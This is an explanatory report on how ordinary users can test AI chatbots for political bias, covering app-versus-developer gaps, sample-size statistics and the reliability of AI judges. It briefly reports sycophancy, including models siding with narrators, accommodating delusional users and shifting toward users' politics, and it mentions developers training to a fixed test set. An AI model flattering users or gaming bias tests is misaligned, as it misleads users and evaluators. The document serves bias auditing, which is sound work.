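The gap between the developer interface and the app could even change which model scored better. On a test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the developer interface (92.8% versus 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% versus 93.9%). These differences are small, and chance may account for some of them. Still, someone who used the developer scores to choose the less biased version of ChatGPT could have picked the more biased one.

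The gap was larger for sycophancy. The researchers gave models pairs of stories about personal conflicts, with the second version reversing who was in the wrong, and counted how often a model sided with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 percentage points more often in the app than through the developer interface.

Wang and colleagues tried adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions, but this barely reduced the differences in accuracy, so outside researchers can't recreate the app simply by copying those instructions. They also couldn't confirm that the app and the developer interface ran exactly the same model.

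The direction of the difference is also hard to predict. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's responses in the app and through the developer interface, using 56 long conversations with delusional or conspiratorial users. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the developer interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was more accepting of pseudoscience through the developer interface, while Gemini 3 Pro was more accepting on the web. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, several differences reversed when the underlying GPT model changed.

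The app and the developer interface can also show different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that, for product recommendations, ChatGPT's app mostly showed editorial and review sites, while the developer interface leaned more toward manufacturers and brands. If something similar happens with political questions, a test of the developer interface could miss partisan sites that app users see, or find ones that they don't.

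None of these comparisons measured political slant, so the size of the gap for politics is unknown. A user who tests the app on their own phone avoids this problem, which is one advantage of a homemade check over a professional one.

Results from both kinds of check go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues found that one developer model's behavior had completely reversed when they retested it two months later. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion and the later Grok 4.3 did not, although both accommodated conservatives. A dashboard is most useful if it gives the exact model version and the test date.

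### What people find when they look for bias

Some research suggests that people without special training can find bias when they look for it. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at Pennsylvania State University in autumn 2023, in which students and staff tried to get biased answers from AI tools for a top prize of $1,000. The 52 participants submitted 75 valid prompts, mostly for ChatGPT, each with a screenshot and an explanation of the bias they saw.

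The researchers adapted 66 of these prompts and ran them repeatedly on nine other language models. They reproduced the bias in 53, or 80%. This suggests that most participants had found more than a chance result, but the standard was generous, because a free-text prompt passed if any of the nine models gave even one biased answer.

For prompts that asked a model to choose between two options, the researchers measured how consistently it picked the same one. But a model can consistently pick the same option without being biased. One participant asked whether to hire an undergraduate or a language model for data analysis, and considered it biased for the AI to choose the language model, though someone could have good reasons to make that choice every time.

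Interviews with nine people who entered the competition also show what people tend to look for. The participants mostly defined bias as stereotypes or a failure to represent certain groups, though one called it an unjustified preference for a particular outcome. None of the definitions that Guo and colleagues report mentions favoring a political party or ideology, although "unjustified preference" could cover it. People checking for political slant may need to be told what forms it takes, especially omission, which is hard to capture in a screenshot.

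Participants could also submit a prompt after trying it only once. The researchers had to repeat the prompts themselves to find out which biases were consistent.

Another approach is to collect the answers for people and show them the pattern. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) did this in *GLEaN* for Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. They used it to generate many portraits for each of 40 descriptions, such as "a doctor" or "a felon", then lined up the faces and took the median color of each pixel to make one composite face per description. Software classified only 6 of the 40 composites as women, and the faces for criminal and marginalized groups tended to have darker skin.

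The researchers showed 291 Americans either these portraits or a conventional data table. Both groups recognized substantial gender and skin-tone bias, but the portraits took 32% less time to view. Both groups also trusted AI less afterward.

Every participant saw evidence of a biased model, so the study can't show how often people would find bias in a balanced one. A composite image also doesn't show how strong a pattern is. The median of a set of portraits could look male whether 60% or 95% of them were men, but a table can give the percentage.

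The data table worked about as well as the composite face, which has no obvious equivalent for political answers. A simple count of refusals, hedges or missing arguments on each side might therefore be enough to make political slant visible to ordinary users, though someone would first have to collect the answers.

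## How many answers does a check need before its result means something?

A user who counts the refusals, hedges or missing arguments on each side needs to know how lopsided the count must be before it suggests slant. Even a neutral assistant gives some uneven answers, because its replies to the same question vary.

### Why one odd answer proves little

A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Developers can turn this randomness off, but the output still varies a little. Research cited in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a guide to testing which brands models recommend, attributes this partly to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Web search adds more variation. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the answers used similar language.

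Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 German voters and asked which party each should support. When they asked again, the model named a different party for about 900 voters (15%), but each party's total was nearly identical. The model also recommended the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did. This gap doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because the formula covers only three issues, but a voter with one recommendation couldn't have seen it.

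How much answers vary depends on the model. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models each political question five times. In one set of open-ended questions, Qwen 3.6 27B gave replies on both sides of the issue for 17.4% of the questions. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was never above 2.2%. These two models' five replies to a question still typically spanned about half a point on a five-point scale, so a user who repeats a question to either one will usually see the same leaning at a different strength.

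### Ten mirrored pairs

Suppose a user runs ten mirrored pairs, and the assistant does more for the left in eight of them. If the assistant were neutral, each pair would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 56 of those contain eight or more heads. Eight pairs favoring the right would have looked just as suspicious, so the count doubles to 112 out of 1,024, or 11%. This is the two-sided p-value from a sign test. For nine out of ten, it is 22 out of 1,024, or about 2%.

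By convention, a result is significant if p is below 5%. Nine out of ten passes and eight does not.

But a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the assistant is neutral, because ten pairs are too few to expose most slants. The number needed depends on s, the share of pairs in which the assistant favors one particular side. To have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), a user needs roughly

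pairs = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(s × (1 − s))) ÷ (s − 0.5))²

The 0.98 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If s is 0.8, the part inside the outer brackets is (0.98 + 0.34) ÷ 0.3, or about 4.4. Its square is just over 19, so the user needs about 20 pairs.

| Share of pairs favoring one side | Pairs needed | Chance that ten pairs would give 9 or 10 for that side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 38% |
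| 70% | 47 | 15% |
| 60% | 194 | 5% |
| 55% | 783 | 2% |

Each pair takes two requests. At two minutes per request, including reading, 194 pairs would take almost 13 hours.

These numbers include only pairs in which the assistant treated the two sides differently, since a sign test drops ties. If it treats both sides equally in half the pairs, the user needs twice as many pairs. If it treats them equally in 95%, the user needs about 400 pairs to get 20 uneven ones, and the more useful finding is probably that uneven treatment is rare.

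### Comparing ratings under two settings

A user may instead want to know whether a setting such as memory changes the slant of the answers. To find out, the user can rate each answer, for example from −3 (favors the left) to +3 (favors the right), and compare the average ratings under each setting.

Let n be the number of answers under each setting and d the true difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations of the ratings. Chance alone makes the measured difference vary, with a standard error of √(2 ÷ n). For 80% power at the 5% threshold, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

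d = 2.80 × √(2 ÷ n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

| Difference (d) | Answers needed per setting | How often a random answer from one setting leans further than one from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 53% |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed. The last row matches the shift of 0.10 that the Princeton audit found when ChatGPT's memory was on. One person would need more than 3,000 rated answers to detect it reliably this way.

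Asking the same questions under both settings can reduce the number of answers needed. Some questions draw more slanted answers than others under either setting, and comparing each question's two answers removes that variation. If the ratings of the two answers correlate at 0.5, the user needs half as many answers, but detecting a shift of 0.1 still takes almost 800 per setting.

### When 200 answers count as 30

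Both formulas assume that the answers are independent, but answers on one topic usually aren't, because whatever tilts one is likely to tilt the rest. A user who asks about gun control 20 times learns a lot about how the assistant treats gun control but little about its politics in general.

If a user collects m answers on each topic, and answers on the same topic correlate at r, the effective number is

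total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 20 answers on each of ten topics and a correlation of 0.3 between answers on the same topic, the 200 answers give about as much information as 30 independent ones. Adding new topics would help far more than adding answers on the same ten, which would barely help because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 33 independent answers.

This affects professional studies too. In one part of their experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models up to 2,700 invented user profiles and 116 survey questions, collecting around 300,000 answers from most models. When they accounted for many answers sharing a profile or question, the typical margin of error grew by a factor of 2.8, as if they had about an eighth as many answers. Their main result held, but 28 of the 176 effects, mostly small ones for race and age, were no longer statistically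 significant.

Testing topics separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a user tests five topics at the 5% threshold and the assistant is neutral on all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests brings the overall chance back to about 5%. Each topic then has to meet a 1% threshold, which requires ten out of ten pairs instead of nine.

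Checking the result after every pair and stopping once it becomes significant has the same effect. Someone who keeps going long enough will get a "significant" result even from a neutral assistant, so the user has to set the number of pairs in advance.

### Errors that more data won't fix

An AI judge can rate hundreds of answers in minutes, but it may have a lean of its own. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) checked three AI judges on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). On average, the judges gave a clearly left-leaning answer 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5. Seven of the eight models in the main test averaged between 25 and 39. If the judges added 15.5 points to every answer, those models would actually fall between about 9 and 23, still left of center but much closer to it. But the check included only one balanced answer, so it is hard to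 tell whether its score reflects a lean in the judges or in the answer itself.

OpenAI has a similar problem with absolute scores. Even the reference answers it created to illustrate objectivity don't score zero for bias under its grading rules, so a score needs something to compare it with.

A constant error cancels out when the same judge rates answers under two settings. If the judge adds 15.5 points to answers both with memory on and with memory off, the difference between them is unchanged. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, rely on this when they measure how far 13 models shift toward a user's politics, and they state that they assume the judges' bias is roughly stable.

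The assumption can fail. When Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models classify 1,063 news articles, the models placed them an average of 0.26 points too far left on a seven-point scale, with much larger errors on far-right articles than on far-left ones. The reference labels described the outlets, so a model counted as wrong might sometimes have been right about a particular article. A judge that underrates strong right-wing slant will also underrate a shift toward the right.

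Judges may also agree less about changes than about positions. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the three AI judges' scores correlated at 0.91 or higher for answers given without information about the user. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift in answers when a user revealed both an identity and an opinion. Comparing two settings removes a judge's constant lean but can make the measurement noisier.

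The user's choice of questions can bias a result just as badly. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. They found that models with moderate overall scores often combined strongly partisan positions that offset each other. For example, a model could be to the left of strong Democrats on guns but to the right of strong Republicans on trade. A user who asked that model only about guns would wrongly conclude that it was left-wing overall, and repeating the questions a thousand times would make that conclusion look more certain.

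The wording of a question can also change the answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of cases for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three commercial models. People who write test questions in their own usual terms may therefore be measuring the assistant's response to those terms.

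Finally, the company may update the model without telling users, and successive versions can behave differently. In the same study, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 1.11 points for Google's Gemma 2 and 1.47 for Gemma 3. A user who tests an assistant with memory on in October and with memory off in November could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of memory. Alternating the settings and finishing within a day or so reduces this risk, but the result applies only to the version tested.

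### How well AI judges agree with people

The best recent evidence on political slant comes from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. Three members of the research team and three AI judges rated the same 200 answers. The median human and AI ratings correlated at 0.85 and fell on the same side (for, against or neutral) for 80.5% of the answers. Ratings from individual people correlated with one another at 0.77 and those from individual AI judges at 0.79, so the judges were about as consistent as the people.

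However, all 200 answers came from open models (those with downloadable weights). Pairs of judges put 70% to 78% of open models' answers on the same side, but only 40% to 58% of answers from the commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Perhaps those answers are more hedged, which makes their leaning harder to identify. Most people use commercial assistants, so the strong agreement with humans may not carry over to the answers they see.

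Other studies found weaker agreement. Fu and colleagues used three judges, whose average rating correlated with human ratings at 0.63 on 100 answers. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same rating as one human rater 80% of the time and as another 62%. The two human raters matched each other only 56% of the time, so much of the disagreement may come from the task rather than the judge.

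*Poli-Bias* reports the lowest agreement. For ratings that people had corrected after seeing an earlier AI judge's verdict, agreement with two newer judges was 0.33 and 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person had already disagreed with an AI on these cases, so they were probably harder than average.

High overall agreement can also conceal problems with particular subjects. Timoneda's two AI judges agreed on 93.9% of their labels, but 507 of their 806 largest disagreements about an answer's stance concerned gun control. A user who relied on one judge could be misled about gun control even if that judge was accurate on most other subjects.

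For a user comparing two settings, the choice of judge may matter less. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used each judge alone, the estimated effects of wording changed by an average of only 0.09 points on the five-point scale. But their estimate of how often changing terms reversed an open model's position in open-ended answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge. A tool for ordinary users should therefore report average differences and present counts that depend on a cutoff, such as reversals, with more caution.

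### A proposed tool

A browser extension could do most of this work for the user. The design below is a proposal. The closest precedent is the extension that the Princeton researchers used for a single study.

The tool would have a fixed set of questions on 40 topics, so users couldn't choose the ones most likely to confirm their suspicions. People from opposing political camps would write the set together, with equal numbers of questions in each side's vocabulary. Each topic would have one mirrored pair and one plain question, such as "Should the city raise the minimum wage?" Spreading the questions over 40 topics provides more independent evidence than asking repeatedly about a few.

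The extension would send each mirrored request twice, in new chats with memory off. It would send each plain question twice with memory on and twice with it off, in random order. That makes 320 requests, which might take several hours and could reach the app's usage limits.

Two AI judges, from companies other than the assistant's maker, would rate the answers without being told which assistant or memory setting had produced them. The tool couldn't hide everything, since a speech for a higher minimum wage reveals which side it supports, and an answer with memory on might mention the user's job. For the mirrored pairs, the judges would therefore rate each text separately on refusals, hedges and specific facts, and the tool would compare the ratings. The user would also rate a few pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts, as a rough check on the judges.

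Suppose the assistant treated both sides equally in 12 of the 40 pairs, favored the left in 18 and favored the right in 10. This is too little evidence to conclude that it leans left, because a neutral assistant would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. A good tool would report that figure, and would also report that 64% of the 28 uneven pairs favored the left, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 79%.

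The tool should also report how large a slant it could have missed. With 28 uneven pairs, it could reliably detect a slant only if the assistant favored one side in about three quarters of them or more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, is a good model. It reports each estimate alongside how much answers vary when nothing changes and the smallest effect the test could detect. Without these figures, a user could easily take "no significant slant" to mean "no slant".

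### What pooling adds and what it costs

Users could pool their results to detect smaller effects. With 80 plain answers per person under each setting, 20 people would provide about 1,600, enough to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations if the answers were independent. But answers from one account probably resemble each other. If they correlated at 0.1, the pool would need about 175 people, close to the 160 in the Princeton audit. Those people would all ask the same 40 questions, so the result might not hold for other questions. People who install such a tool may also differ from other users, especially if they already suspected bias.

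Whoever pools the answers would also need to know each person's politics. If memory shifts answers to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans, the overall average might stay the same even though everyone's answers had changed.

Pooling therefore puts privacy at risk, because users would have to reveal their politics, and personalized answers can contain details from earlier conversations. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy, participants in the Princeton audit read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. The researchers then ran software to remove sensitive information. The proposed tool could protect privacy further by uploading only ratings, but then nobody could check the judges' work.

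Even someone who never joins the pool would give up some privacy. The extension would need access to the user's account, and the companies that run the AI judges would receive the answers. A small judge on the user's own computer would keep the answers there but might be less accurate. The test questions could also enter the assistant's memory and affect later answers, so the extension would have to delete those chats and any memories they created.

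A developer could also train its model to do well on a fixed set of questions. The tool's operators could keep some questions secret and replace others regularly, though this would make results from different months harder to compare.

For one person, the tool could reveal that an assistant often refuses one side's requests, or that memory changes its answers by about half a standard deviation or more. It couldn't detect a shift as small as the one in the Princeton audit, find a fact that the assistant omits from every answer, or show whether the assistant has changed the user's mind. It also couldn't show whether two sides deserve equal treatment on a subject where the evidence favors one of them. Users could add their own questions, but the tool should report those results separately, since people tend to choose questions where they already expect bias.
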